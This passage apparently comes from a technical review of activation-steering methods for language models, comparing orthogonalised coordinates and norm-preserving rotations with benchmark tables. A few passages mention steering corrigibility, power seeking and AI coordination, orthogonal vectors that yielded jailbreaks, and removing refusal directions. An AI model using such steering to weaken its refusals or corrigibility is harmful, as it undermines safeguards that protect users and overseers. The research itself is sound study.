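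When vectors overlap, the result of setting depends on the order, because the last attribute set always reaches its target but disturbs the one before it. Suppose the activation (2, 0.6) should end up with an overlap of 3 with u₁ and 1 with u₂. Setting u₁ first moves it to (3, 0.6). Setting u₂ then moves it to (1.59, −0.46), which has the right overlap with u₂ but an overlap of only 1.59 with u₁. In the opposite order, it ends at (3, 0.02), which has the right overlap with u₁ but an overlap of 2.41 with u₂.

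Setting coordinates avoids this. Setting them to 2 and 0.5 gives 2u₁ + 0.5u₂ = (2.4, 0.3) in either order, because changing one coordinate leaves the other unchanged. Ogasawara and colleagues prove that their method is order-independent in this sense, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the attributes as independent. The activation (2.4, 0.3) has an overlap of 2.1 with u₂, most of it from u₁. If later layers respond to overlaps rather than to these coordinates, steering the first attribute will still affect the second.

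Setting also discards anything else the model had encoded in those dimensions, because every token ends up with the same coordinates. Ogasawara and colleagues expect this to matter little when there are only a few steering vectors among thousands of dimensions.

### Pushing a coordinate is plain addition

One appendix to their paper offers adding to a coordinate as an alternative to setting it. But adding δ to coordinate j gives

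r + QV(z + δe_j) = x + δu_j

where e_j is now the list with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. The product QVe_j is just the original steering vector u_j, so the result is ordinary activation addition. In the two-dimensional example, raising the first coordinate by 0.5 gives 1.7u₁ + 1u₂ = (2.5, 0.6), which is the original activation plus 0.5u₁. Changing coordinates therefore makes no difference unless one also sets positions.

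However, the paper's opening table includes an orthogonal additive method that performed differently from plain addition. In a test that steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and towards warmth, both methods gave 51.5% sycophantic answers, but the orthogonal method gave 42% warm answers and plain addition gave 30%. Ogasawara and colleagues never define the orthogonal method. Another appendix describes orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which is the Gram-Schmidt step and would change the direction of the combined steering vector. If they used that step here, the improvement is evidence for Gram-Schmidt rather than for the change of coordinates. A difference in steering strength between the two runs could also explain the improvement.

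### Results on pairs of traits

Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits on Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions. The traits were willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, corrigibility, power seeking, wealth seeking and myopia. They scored each trait by how much the model favoured the matching answer over the other, using its raw scores (logits) for the two answer letters.

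First, they calibrated each steering vector separately. They found the range of strengths over which the trait's score rose steadily, then relabelled its ends as −1 and 1. For power seeking, the effect levelled off below about −0.6 and peaked near 0.5, so these became −1 and 1. The same label then means a comparable amount of steering for every trait.

Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the other trait's strength goes from −2 to 2. Range is how far a trait's score can move as its own strength goes from −1 to 1. The table gives averages of both measures for the pairs whose vectors had cosines between 0.62 and 0.87.

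| Method | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Range with other trait at −1 | Range with other trait at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting, original vectors | 0.98 for the trait set first, 0.36 for the trait set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting, orthogonal coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting rather than from orthogonality. Setting with the original vectors already doubles the average range when the other trait is at −1, and changing coordinates does not increase that average further. The sensitivity of 0.83 applies to both traits, but it is worse than the 0.36 that the original vectors give for the trait set last.

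Orthogonal coordinates make control more even across traits. With the other trait at −1, the smallest range for any trait rises from 0.22 to 1.54. In the pair with the highest cosine, the range for power seeking falls from 4.65 to 3.27 while the range for coordination rises from 0.96 to 1.97, which may be preferable for someone who needs both traits to respond. The advantage is also clearer in the answers the model chose. When the other trait was at −1, the share of matching answers could move by 33 percentage points with orthogonal coordinates and 23 without them. When the other trait was at 1, it could move by 28 and 25 points, respectively.

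The vectors for wealth seeking and myopia have a cosine of only 0.03, so orthogonal coordinates change almost nothing for this pair. But the sensitivity of wealth seeking is still 0.57 with addition and 0.22 with setting, which means overlap cannot be the main reason for the difference between the two methods. Some of it may come from testing strengths up to twice the calibrated limits, where repeated pushes can overshoot.

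The pattern was weaker on a newer model, Qwen3 8B. Setting with orthogonal coordinates gave a wider range than addition when the other trait was at −1 (0.69 compared with 0.54), but a narrower range when it was at 1 (0.38 compared with 0.62).

The team also had GPT-5-mini rate written answers from 0 to 10 for six of the trait pairings. The average ranges were 2.24 and 3.29 with orthogonal coordinates, against 1.95 and 2.79 with addition. Setting coordinates with the original vectors had almost no effect, with ranges of 0.09 and 0.16. This may be weaker evidence for orthogonality than it looks, because setting coordinates with the original vectors worked well in the multiple-choice tests, and nothing in the geometry predicts that its effect would nearly vanish for every pair. The team also told GPT-5-mini to ignore factual errors and unfinished answers, and did not rate coherence, so the scores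 do not measure how well the steered model wrote.

### When removing the overlap makes results worse

In another experiment, Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards less bias, less toxicity and more truthfulness. They used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes; Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Each item offered two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

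| Method | BBQ | Toxigen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Addition, not calibrated | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Addition, calibrated | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting, original vectors | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting, orthogonal coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Setting with the original vectors did best on all three. Orthogonal coordinates lowered the scores by 1 to 5.5 points, though they still beat addition easily. This may be because the three goals support one another. If a push towards truthfulness also reduces bias, separating the attributes removes some of that benefit. The experiments on pairs of traits measured how well each trait could move independently, which is a different goal from raising every score at once.

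Calibration mattered more than orthogonality here. Adding steering vectors without calibration reduced the model's performance to chance level or below, and even with calibration, adding them never beat the unsteered model.

### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Steering directions at right angles can control the same behaviour, although orthogonalisation assumes that they control different ones. A 2024 forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, gives an example. The post starts with a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python when added at layer 8. The model wrote a Python class named "Bomb" when asked how to build a bomb.

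The author then searched for other vectors with the same effect. Gradient descent adjusted each new vector until the activations at layer 16 resembled those the original vector produced. After every step, a projection made the new vector orthogonal to the original and to all the vectors found so far. At most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in the model's activation space. The search found 1,558 before the vectors began to shrink to zero, and more than 800 of them made the model write code. Later ones mostly produced refusals or jailbreaks.

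These vectors were not interchangeable with the original. They had norms of around 20, compared with 7 for the original, and the ones the author scaled down to 7 no longer produced code. Steering with the average of the first 20 also led to a refusal. That average is a poor test of whether the vectors combine, because the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each of them. When the author scaled the averages back up, they produced code.

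A single "code" direction inside the model could explain this only to a limited extent. The squared cosines of orthogonal vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 of them can have a typical cosine of no more than 0.035. Since they are nearly three times as long as the original vector, they would push the model equally far along that direction only if the original's cosine with it was about 0.1 or less. The author suggests that the model may store common features such as coding in several redundant ways, or that the vectors may work by causing activations unlike any the model normally produces. The vectors' unusual length supports the second explanation, but they also worked on other prompts, which counts against it. The author considers neither explanation fully correct.

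The search shows that vectors orthogonal at one layer can still have the same effect, because later layers do not preserve angles and can turn very different inputs into similar activations. It does not show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way, since it deliberately targeted orthogonal vectors with the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, likewise found that removing one refusal direction from the activations weakened another, orthogonal refusal direction in later layers.

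*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examines models in which steering towards one behaviour also triggers another, and finds that overlap between the two steering vectors cannot fully explain the effect. The researchers made the target behaviour's vector orthogonal to the other behaviour's vector at every layer by subtracting the overlap. The modified vector still produced the target behaviour, but it could still trigger the other one too, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in the three cases tested.

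### Warmth without sycophancy

Two attributes can also be hard to separate because the model rarely represents one without the other. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a model that was warm but not sycophantic. A therapy chatbot, for example, should comfort people without agreeing with everything they say. The table gives the share of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers that showed each trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
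|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy, by addition | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth, by addition | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, by setting orthogonal coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering away from sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points. Adding the warmth vector recovered only 3.5 of them, while setting orthogonal coordinates recovered 16.5, which still left the model 18.5 points less warm than without steering. Because the comparison changes both the coordinates and the way of steering, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from orthogonality.

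When the team plotted the activations along the warmth and sycophancy vectors, the region for warm but not sycophantic replies was almost empty. Orthogonalising the vectors made the plot clearer but did not fill that region. A lack of suitable texts does not seem to be the cause. For the warmth vector, the team had language models write 1,000 sets of five replies, from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts and the degree of agreement the same. In 503 of the sets, the correct reply contradicted something the user believed. A separate model reviewed these sets and found no reply that endorsed the false belief.

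Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some examples inherently show both traits. They also suggest that the model represents high sycophancy and low warmth in similar ways. If so, steering away from sycophancy should have made the model warmer, which is the opposite of their result. The sycophancy vector may also capture an agreeable tone as well as actual agreement. The warmth vector may partly represent length, since the warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets.

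A change of coordinates can place an activation exactly in the empty region, but it cannot make the model respond as intended there. Because there are almost no examples nearby, the developer has little evidence of what the model will write.

### Learning orthogonal directions

Some methods learn to separate the attributes instead of calculating the separation directly. MAT-Steer (Nguyen et al., 2025) learns one steering vector for each attribute, together with a gate that sets how strongly the vector is applied to each token. Training moves the activations of undesirable examples towards those of desirable ones, while penalising overlap between the vectors and encouraging the gates to stay closed on most tokens. The vectors end up only approximately orthogonal because the overlap penalty competes with the other training objectives. Unlike Gram-Schmidt, however, training can keep some overlap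 where it helps.

Comparisons with MAT-Steer are inconclusive. Its published gains on BBQ, Toxigen and TruthfulQA were 8.5, 9.5 and 12 points, close to the 10, 6 and 15.5 points that Ogasawara and colleagues gained by setting orthogonal coordinates. But they could not fully reproduce the original data split or adapt the code. Their unsteered model also started much higher, at 89% on Toxigen against 48.1% for MAT-Steer's, so gains of the same size are not equivalent.

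*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives each attribute several directions instead of one. Its method, MSRS, first finds a shared subspace, a small set of directions that captures what the attributes' average activations have in common. For each attribute in turn, it then removes the shared directions and those already assigned to earlier attributes, and keeps the most important directions in what remains. This is Gram-Schmidt applied to groups of directions, so the order of the attributes still matters. But the common component gets its own directions instead of being assigned to whichever attribute comes first, and complex attributes can have more directions than simple ones.

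These directions are only a starting point for training. MSRS changes an activation h to

h′ = h + Rᵀ diag(m(h)) (Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions, and Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along them. The learned parameters W and b produce a target for each coordinate, and a small network m gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 sets the coordinate to its target, and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged. This method therefore also sets coordinates, but its targets are learned and vary from token to token. Training favors correct answers, an R close to the original directions, and low weights on directions that belong to other attributes.

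Separating the attributes helped on most tests. Compared with training everything in one common space, MSRS raised the average TruthfulQA score from 39.6 to 42.5 and a measure of appropriate refusal from 0.451 to 0.529, while the BBQ score stayed at 0.637. But models that also had a shared subspace did better than models with only separate ones, and performance peaked when the shared part made up roughly 20% to 30% of the directions.

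On Llama 3 8B Instruct, MSRS also beat MAT-Steer on all ten measures that Jiang and colleagues compared. MAT-Steer lowered the refusal score from 0.491 without steering to 0.420, while contrastive activation addition, which doesn't address overlap, left it nearly unchanged at 0.493. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, so they may not have used the best settings for MAT-Steer.

Training did not remove the limit on how many attributes can be steered at once. Jiang and colleagues tested up to ten and found strong improvements with two to four attributes and weaker ones with five to eight. With nine or ten, some attributes scored the same as or worse than without steering. The researchers say this happens because the attributes share a subspace, where those with strong effects, such as refusal, overpower the weaker ones.

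## Keeping the length of an activation fixed

Making steering directions orthogonal removes their overlap, but adding them still changes the activation's length. Deng's tests suggest that excess length is a main cause of garbled text. Norm-preserving steering methods can address this by restoring each activation's original length after steering, so that only its direction changes.

### Why length could matter despite normalisation

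The stream's length matters because each attention and MLP block adds its output to the stream itself, even though the block works on a rescaled copy. If the stream has length 10 and a block adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the stream turns by 16.7°. If steering has stretched the stream to length 20, the same output turns it by only 8.5°.

A longer residual stream vector therefore reduces the relative contribution of later layers. These layers then receive inputs with too much early content relative to later content, unlike the inputs they were trained on.

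Restoring the length makes most sense if activations at a given layer normally have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats activations as points on a sphere for this reason. However, in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that how similar the lengths are depends on the model. They measured activations at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through seven models. The standard deviation of the length was 6% to 9% of the mean in the six Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B.

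Activation norms also vary with token position. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can have a far larger norm than those of the other tokens in the prompt, so norm-preserving methods usually keep each token's own norm instead of rescaling all tokens to a common one.

### Rescaling after addition is a rotation

If an activation h has length 10, adding a steering vector of length 5 at right angles to it gives a vector of length √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2. This vector is turned 26.6° from h, the angle whose tangent is 5/10. Multiplying it by 10/11.2 restores the length to 10, leaving 8.9 along the original direction and 4.5 along the steering direction. Rotating h by 26.6° towards the steering direction gives the same vector.

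The effect of a push depends on where the activation starts. For a unit steering vector u and strength α, the new length is

‖h′‖ = √(‖h‖² + 2α(h · u) + α²)

The table applies the same push of 5 to three activations of length 10.

| Starting angle to the steering vector | New length | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 13.2 | 19.1° |
| 90° | 11.2 | 26.6° |
| 120° | 8.7 | 30.0° |

In *Spherical Steering*, You, Deng and Chen (2026) object to addition because of this uncontrolled change in length. The angle by which addition turns the activation also varies, and rescaling afterwards doesn't correct that. The angle depends partly on the activation's length. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 20 turns it by only 14°.

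For the next block, plain addition to the stream already acts as a rotation, because the block's normalisation step rescales (10, 5) and (8.9, 4.5) to the same vector. Restoring the length can therefore matter only when later outputs are added to the stream. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by comparing plain addition with addition followed by rescaling. The two methods had similar task scores and perplexity at every strength they tried, so rescaling alone did not reliably make steering more stable.

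### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, replace the push with a rotation inside a fixed plane. They prepare the plane as follows:

1. Compute a difference-of-means steering vector at each normalisation step in the model, of which there are two per layer. These vectors are the candidate directions.
2. Choose the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others, and scale it to length 1. This is b₁.
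3. Find the direction along which the candidates vary most (their first principal component), and make it orthogonal to b₁ with a Gram-Schmidt step. This is b₂.

An activation has coordinates x = h · b₁ and y = h · b₂ in this plane. The part of h inside the plane is p = xb₁ + yb₂, and the rest is h − p. One formula turns the inside part by an angle φ:

h′ = (h − p) + (x cos φ − y sin φ)b₁ + (x sin φ + y cos φ)b₂

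Another sets it to a target angle θ, measured from b₁:

h′ = (h − p) + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

For example, let b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 4, 12). The part of h in the plane of b₁ and b₂ is (3, 4), which has length 5 and lies 53° from b₁. Turning this part by 90° changes h to (−4, 3, 12), while setting its angle from b₁ to 90° changes h to (0, 5, 12). Both results have length 13, the same as h.

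Vu and Nguyen use the target-angle formula. An adaptive version applies it only when x is positive, so activations that point away from the attribute are left unchanged. They steer the normalised copy just before it enters each attention and MLP block, rather than the stream itself. Keeping the length fixed matters more there because nothing rescales the copy before the block uses it. Attention scores come from multiplying two tokens' copies together, so making the copies 12% longer would raise the scores by about 25%.

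A practical advantage of rotation is that an angle means the same thing at every layer, however long the activations are, so one angle between 0° and 360° replaces a separate strength for each layer. Rotation did not make steering much stronger, though. When Vu and Nguyen tuned addition layer by layer on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, its effect on refusals came within two percentage points of their method's on every measure. This would be expected if addition already works by rotating the activation. As they point out, addition can turn an activation only as far as the direction of the steering vector, always by less than 180°, while an explicit rotation can turn it by any angle.

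They also steered emotions and had another language model rate the text. The happiness rating rose gradually as the target angle went from 0° to 140°, stayed high until 180°, and was low again by 310°.

They also tested general abilities at 10° intervals, using small versions of six benchmarks with 100 questions each. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the unsteered model. The main exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped at angles between about 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the plane also contained other features of this small model. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text. Generation slowed by less than 4%.

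### A fixed length does not guarantee fluent text

Vu and Nguyen also tried a separate plane for each activation, containing that activation and the attribute's direction. Most earlier methods, including addition, work in this plane. The table compares the perplexity of steered text, as scored by the unsteered model. The averages and maxima are over all target angles.

| Model | No steering | Fixed plane: average | Fixed plane: maximum | Activation's own plane: average | Activation's own plane: maximum |
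|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

Both versions keep the length fixed, so length can't explain the spikes. Vu and Nguyen attribute them to unrelated features in the activation's own plane. The size of the rotation is another likely cause. When the plane is fixed, most of the activation lies outside it and doesn't change. For example, rotating the vector (3, 4, 12) in the plane of its first two coordinates can turn it by at most about 45° overall, which happens when the part in the plane reverses to give (−3, −4, 12). When the plane passes through the activation, the whole vector turns. Setting the angle to 0° then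 makes every steered activation point along b₁ and erases everything else it represented.

The average perplexities can be misleading, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can have a low perplexity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activation's own plane has the lowest average despite the spikes.

### The claim that Angular Steering changes the length

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue that the target-angle formula does not preserve norms, and blame this for incoherent text in small models. But Pythagoras shows that it does. The outside part, h − p, is at right angles to the plane. The formula replaces p with another vector of length ‖p‖ in the same plane, so

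‖h′‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖²

Their proof considers a target angle of 0°, where they expect the formula to leave h unchanged. They correctly show that it changes h unless the inside part already points along b₁. They then conclude that the length of h must also change, which does not follow, since two different vectors can have the same length. In the example, setting the angle to 0° turns (3, 4, 12) into (5, 0, 12), and both have length 13.

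The valid part of the argument is that the formula sets an activation's angle to a target value instead of rotating the activation by a given angle. This is not an error, since Vu and Nguyen present the formula as a way to reach a target. But setting the angle, like setting coordinates, erases whatever the model had encoded in it. Rotating by a fixed angle, as Dang and Ngo do, keeps the differences between activations.

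The same angle therefore has different effects in the two formulas. Suppose two activations lie at 30° and 150° in the plane. Setting both to 200° gives them the same direction, while turning both by 200° leaves them at 230° and 350°. Dang and Ngo compared the formulas at equal values of θ to isolate the effect of norm preservation, but the steered activations in that comparison differ in direction, not length.

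They also propose steering only at certain layers. At each layer, they take the average activation of each of the two sets of examples and calculate its overlap with the attribute's direction. They steer where one overlap is positive and the other is negative. This is meant to skip layers where the model does not yet separate the two sets. But the signs are an imperfect guide to separation. The rule would accept a layer with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 and reject one with overlaps of 9 and 1, where the averages are eight times as far apart along the attribute's direction.

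The perplexity curves are much steadier. Dang and Ngo measured the perplexity of the steered text every 10 degrees in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It never exceeded their threshold of 2 with their method, but it often did with both versions of Angular Steering, especially in the smallest models. Since all three methods keep the length fixed, the improvement must come from steering fewer layers, from turning the activation instead of setting its angle, or from both. The threshold would miss some failures, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

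### Spherical Steering

You and colleagues rotate the whole activation along the shortest path towards the steering vector. If h has length r and lies at an angle ω to the unit steering vector u, the new activation is

h′ = r [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω · h/r + sin(tω) / sin ω · u]

The number t sets what fraction of the angle between h and u to cover, from 0 for no change to 1 for an activation that points exactly along u. If h has length 10 and starts at right angles to u, then t = 0.3 turns it by 27°. The result has 8.9 along the original direction and 4.5 along u, almost the same as adding a push of 5 and rescaling. The two methods treat other tokens differently, because a fixed t turns an activation further if it starts further from u, regardless of its length.

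A gate chooses t separately for each token. It first calculates

δ = −tanh(20c)

where c is the activation's cosine similarity with u, and 20 is a typical setting for how sharply the gate responds. The value of δ is close to 1 for activations that point away from u and close to −1 for those that point towards it. Below a threshold τ, the gate leaves the activation alone. Above it,

t = m(δ − τ)/(1 − τ)

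where m is the maximum strength. With τ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, a cosine of −0.05 gives δ = 0.76 and t = 0.53, which turns the activation by 49°. A cosine of 0.05 gives δ = −0.76, so nothing happens. A small difference in direction can thus decide between a large turn and none.

You and colleagues calculated u from the model's activations on correct and incorrect answers. The table shows results on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice score is the average of three accuracy measures. The open-ended score multiplies the percentage of answers that a judge model rated true by the percentage rated informative.

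| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B: open-ended | Qwen2.5-7B: multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 42.1 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 76.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

The gains varied on other multiple-choice tests. The Llama model's accuracy in choosing the better ending for a story rose from 75% to 89%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by only 1.5 points. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 72.0%, compared with 65.7% when using addition.

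These are large improvements over addition, but they may not come from keeping the length fixed. The gate explains some of the difference, since addition was tested without one. Rotation still beat addition on the Qwen model when the gate was removed, but open-ended answers then got much worse at high strengths. Even without the gate, the two methods also differ in how far they turn individual tokens. You et al. also found that the activations for true and false answers differed in length by less than 1% at every layer. This suggests that truthfulness doesn't depend on length, but it doesn't show that changing the length does harm.

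Strong rotation can ruin the answers even though the activation's length stays fixed. You et al. varied the maximum rotation strength on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction tuning.

| Maximum strength | Multiple-choice accuracy (strictest measure) | True | Informative | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
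| 0.7 | 41.6 | 86.1 | 42.8 | 36.9 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

At full strength, nearly all the answers were true but only about one in nine was informative. The prompt included an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, and such answers probably account for much of this result. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising as the strength increased, so multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed the problem.

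### Varying angle and length separately

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their experiments to separate the two effects. They describe a steered activation by its cosine similarity with the steering vector, γ, and by its length relative to the original, β:

h′ = βr(γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here r is the original length and w is the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to u. Changing β alters the length alone, and changing γ alters the direction alone. They compared six ways of steering:

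| Method | Keeps the length | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | no | no |
| Addition, then rescaling | yes | no |
| Matched addition, with a push chosen for each token | no | yes |
| Rotation to a target cosine | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Rotation to a target cosine, then scaling by β | only if β = 1 | yes |

The seven models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector was a difference of averages from 256 pairs of texts. The attributes were truthfulness, non-toxicity and positive sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva steered the residual stream at every token, in one layer three quarters of the way through the model. They divided the steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages by the unsteered model's perplexity.

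For the attributes tested, the information is in the direction of the activations, not their length. Simple classifiers were trained to recognise each attribute from the activations. Scaling all activations to length 1 changed the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. On one sentiment dataset, for example, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% before scaling and 92.4% after. Classifiers that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, about the same as guessing, even for Gemma, whose activations vary greatly in length.

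They then held the cosine fixed and varied the length. The table gives the average perplexity ratio, where 1 means no damage.

| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and this length was the best in all 70 comparisons. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and its perplexity ratio fell from 453 to 282. The best length may be greater, since 1.2 times the original was the largest tested. Length had little effect on the steered attribute. At each cosine, scores on the steering tasks differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths.

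Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the attribute and the length controls stability. Their results support the claim about the angle better than the claim about the length, because the angle also affects stability far more than the length does. At the original length, raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplied perplexity by 89.

Extra length also helps mainly at strengths too high for practical use. Text with a perplexity 83.5 times the normal level is still badly damaged. At a cosine of 0.3, steering improved the task scores by an average of 6.0 points, and length made little difference. At 0.5, the improvement was 6.7 points at the original length and 7.3 with the longer activation, but perplexity was six to eight times normal. At 0.7, the improvement shrank to between 2 and 5 points.

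Matched addition gave similar evidence. When a token's activation starts at right angles to the steering vector, matched addition lengthens it by 5% at a cosine of 0.3, by 15% at 0.5 and by 40% at 0.7. At high cosines, matched addition had much lower perplexity than the length-preserving rotation to the same direction and kept more of the model's accuracy on MMLU. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of safety steering, found the opposite, with a norm-preserving update handling harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. That comparison didn't measure perplexity, so both findings can be right.

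### Why a longer activation can help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold the attribute without losing other information. At a fixed length, adding length along u shrinks the rest of the activation. If an activation starts at right angles to u, its original content keeps 95% of its length when steering brings the cosine with u to 0.3, but only 71% at 0.7.

Normalisation makes this explanation doubtful. The next block receives exactly the same input whether β is 1 or 1.2, so the extra length gives it no more information. What changes is the sum. If x is the steered activation before scaling and f is the next block's output, the stream becomes

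βx + f = β(x + f/β)

The factor β outside the brackets has no effect on later blocks or on the normalisation before the model's final output. Scaling every activation by 1.2 is therefore equivalent to keeping the original length and shrinking the output of every later block by 17%.

On this reading, a strong turn makes the later blocks produce unhelpful outputs, and reducing the influence of those outputs limits the damage. This would also explain why extra length slightly raised perplexity at a cosine of 0.1, where the later blocks were still working normally and their full contribution was useful. If so, the original length is a sensible default for gentle steering, but there is no particular reason to keep it once the direction is far from normal.

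How well the model writes depends on more than the length of the activations and the average angle by which they are rotated. At large angles, rotating every token by the same angle led to much higher perplexity than adding a vector and rescaling, although both methods kept the length fixed and Aparin and Gaintseva had matched their average cosines. The difference must come from how the rotation is distributed across tokens. The unusually long first token may be partly responsible. Adding a vector that rotates an activation of length 10 by 27° rotates one of length 100 by only 3°, so addition changes the first token's direction much less than a fixed rotation does. Models often use that token as a default target for attention, but Aparin and Gaintseva did not test whether rotating it caused the damage.

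Changing the rest of the activation also raises perplexity. Another experiment kept the length and the cosine with u fixed and turned only the remaining part, w, by 0.2 radians (about 11°). Perplexity rose by a further 22% or so on average, and by up to 43% when the turn followed directions in which activations normally vary a lot. Steering towards a second attribute turns w in the same way.

Several attributes must also share the same fixed length. For orthogonal directions, the squared cosines add up, so three attributes with a cosine of 0.4 each together take up as much of the activation as one attribute at 0.69. In the tests with one attribute, perplexity rose about 150-fold at a cosine close to that.

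## Combining directions at fixed length in the attention output

GEMS, which Deng proposed in June 2026, steers several attributes at once. It turns the attention output slightly towards all of them while keeping the output's length fixed. In Deng's tests, making the same change to a whole layer's output garbled the text.

### The algorithm

As in the tests of plain addition, Deng computes the steering vectors separately for each layer from a short statement of principle and a neutral prompt. The statement for empathy begins "True empathy demands the complete dismantling of our defensive ego".

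During generation, GEMS changes the attention output a at each chosen layer, separately for every new token. If a has norm n, the steps for three attributes are:

1. Divide a by n to get its direction, the unit vector u.
2. Apply Gram-Schmidt to the steering vectors, with u at the head of the list. The resulting directions, e₁, e₂ and e₃, are orthogonal to the attention output and to one another.
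3. Take the chosen weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and calculate a weight for the original direction that makes the squares add up to 1: w₀ = √(1 − w₁² − w₂² − w₃²).
4. Form the weighted superposition t = n(w₀u + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃). The four directions are orthogonal, so t has length n.
5. Blend the original with this target: b = (1 − E)a + Et. The number E lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the layer.
6. Rescale b to length n and use it in place of a.

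This example combines two attributes in three dimensions. The attention output is (10, 0, 0), and the steering vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing the first vector's overlap with the attention output leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which normalizes to e₁ = (0, 1, 0). The second vector has no overlap with the attention output, but removing its overlap of 0.6 with e₁ leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which normalizes to e₂ = (0, 0, 1). Weights of 0.48 and 0.36 leave a weight of 0.8 for the original direction, so the target is (8, 4.8, 3.6), which has length 10. At E = 0.5, the blend of the attention output and the target is (9, 2.4, 1.8), which has length 9.49. Rescaling it to length 10 gives (9.49, 2.53, 1.90).

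GEMS does not modify prompt tokens during generation. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the code does not apply steering in any pass with more than one token. That pass also produces the first new token, so steering can only affect the second new token onwards. For the perplexity and projection tests, which run the model over existing text, Deng removed this rule and modified every token.

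The extra computation is negligible. Deng estimates about 50,000 operations per token at each steered layer of the main test model, compared with about 150 million for the layer itself.

### How far the published setting turns the attention output

In Deng's main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, GEMS acts on layers 9 to 20, the same layers as plain addition. The three weights are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. Their squares add up to 0.0224, so the original direction has a weight of √(1 − 0.0224) = 0.989. The target is only 8.6° away from the original attention output.

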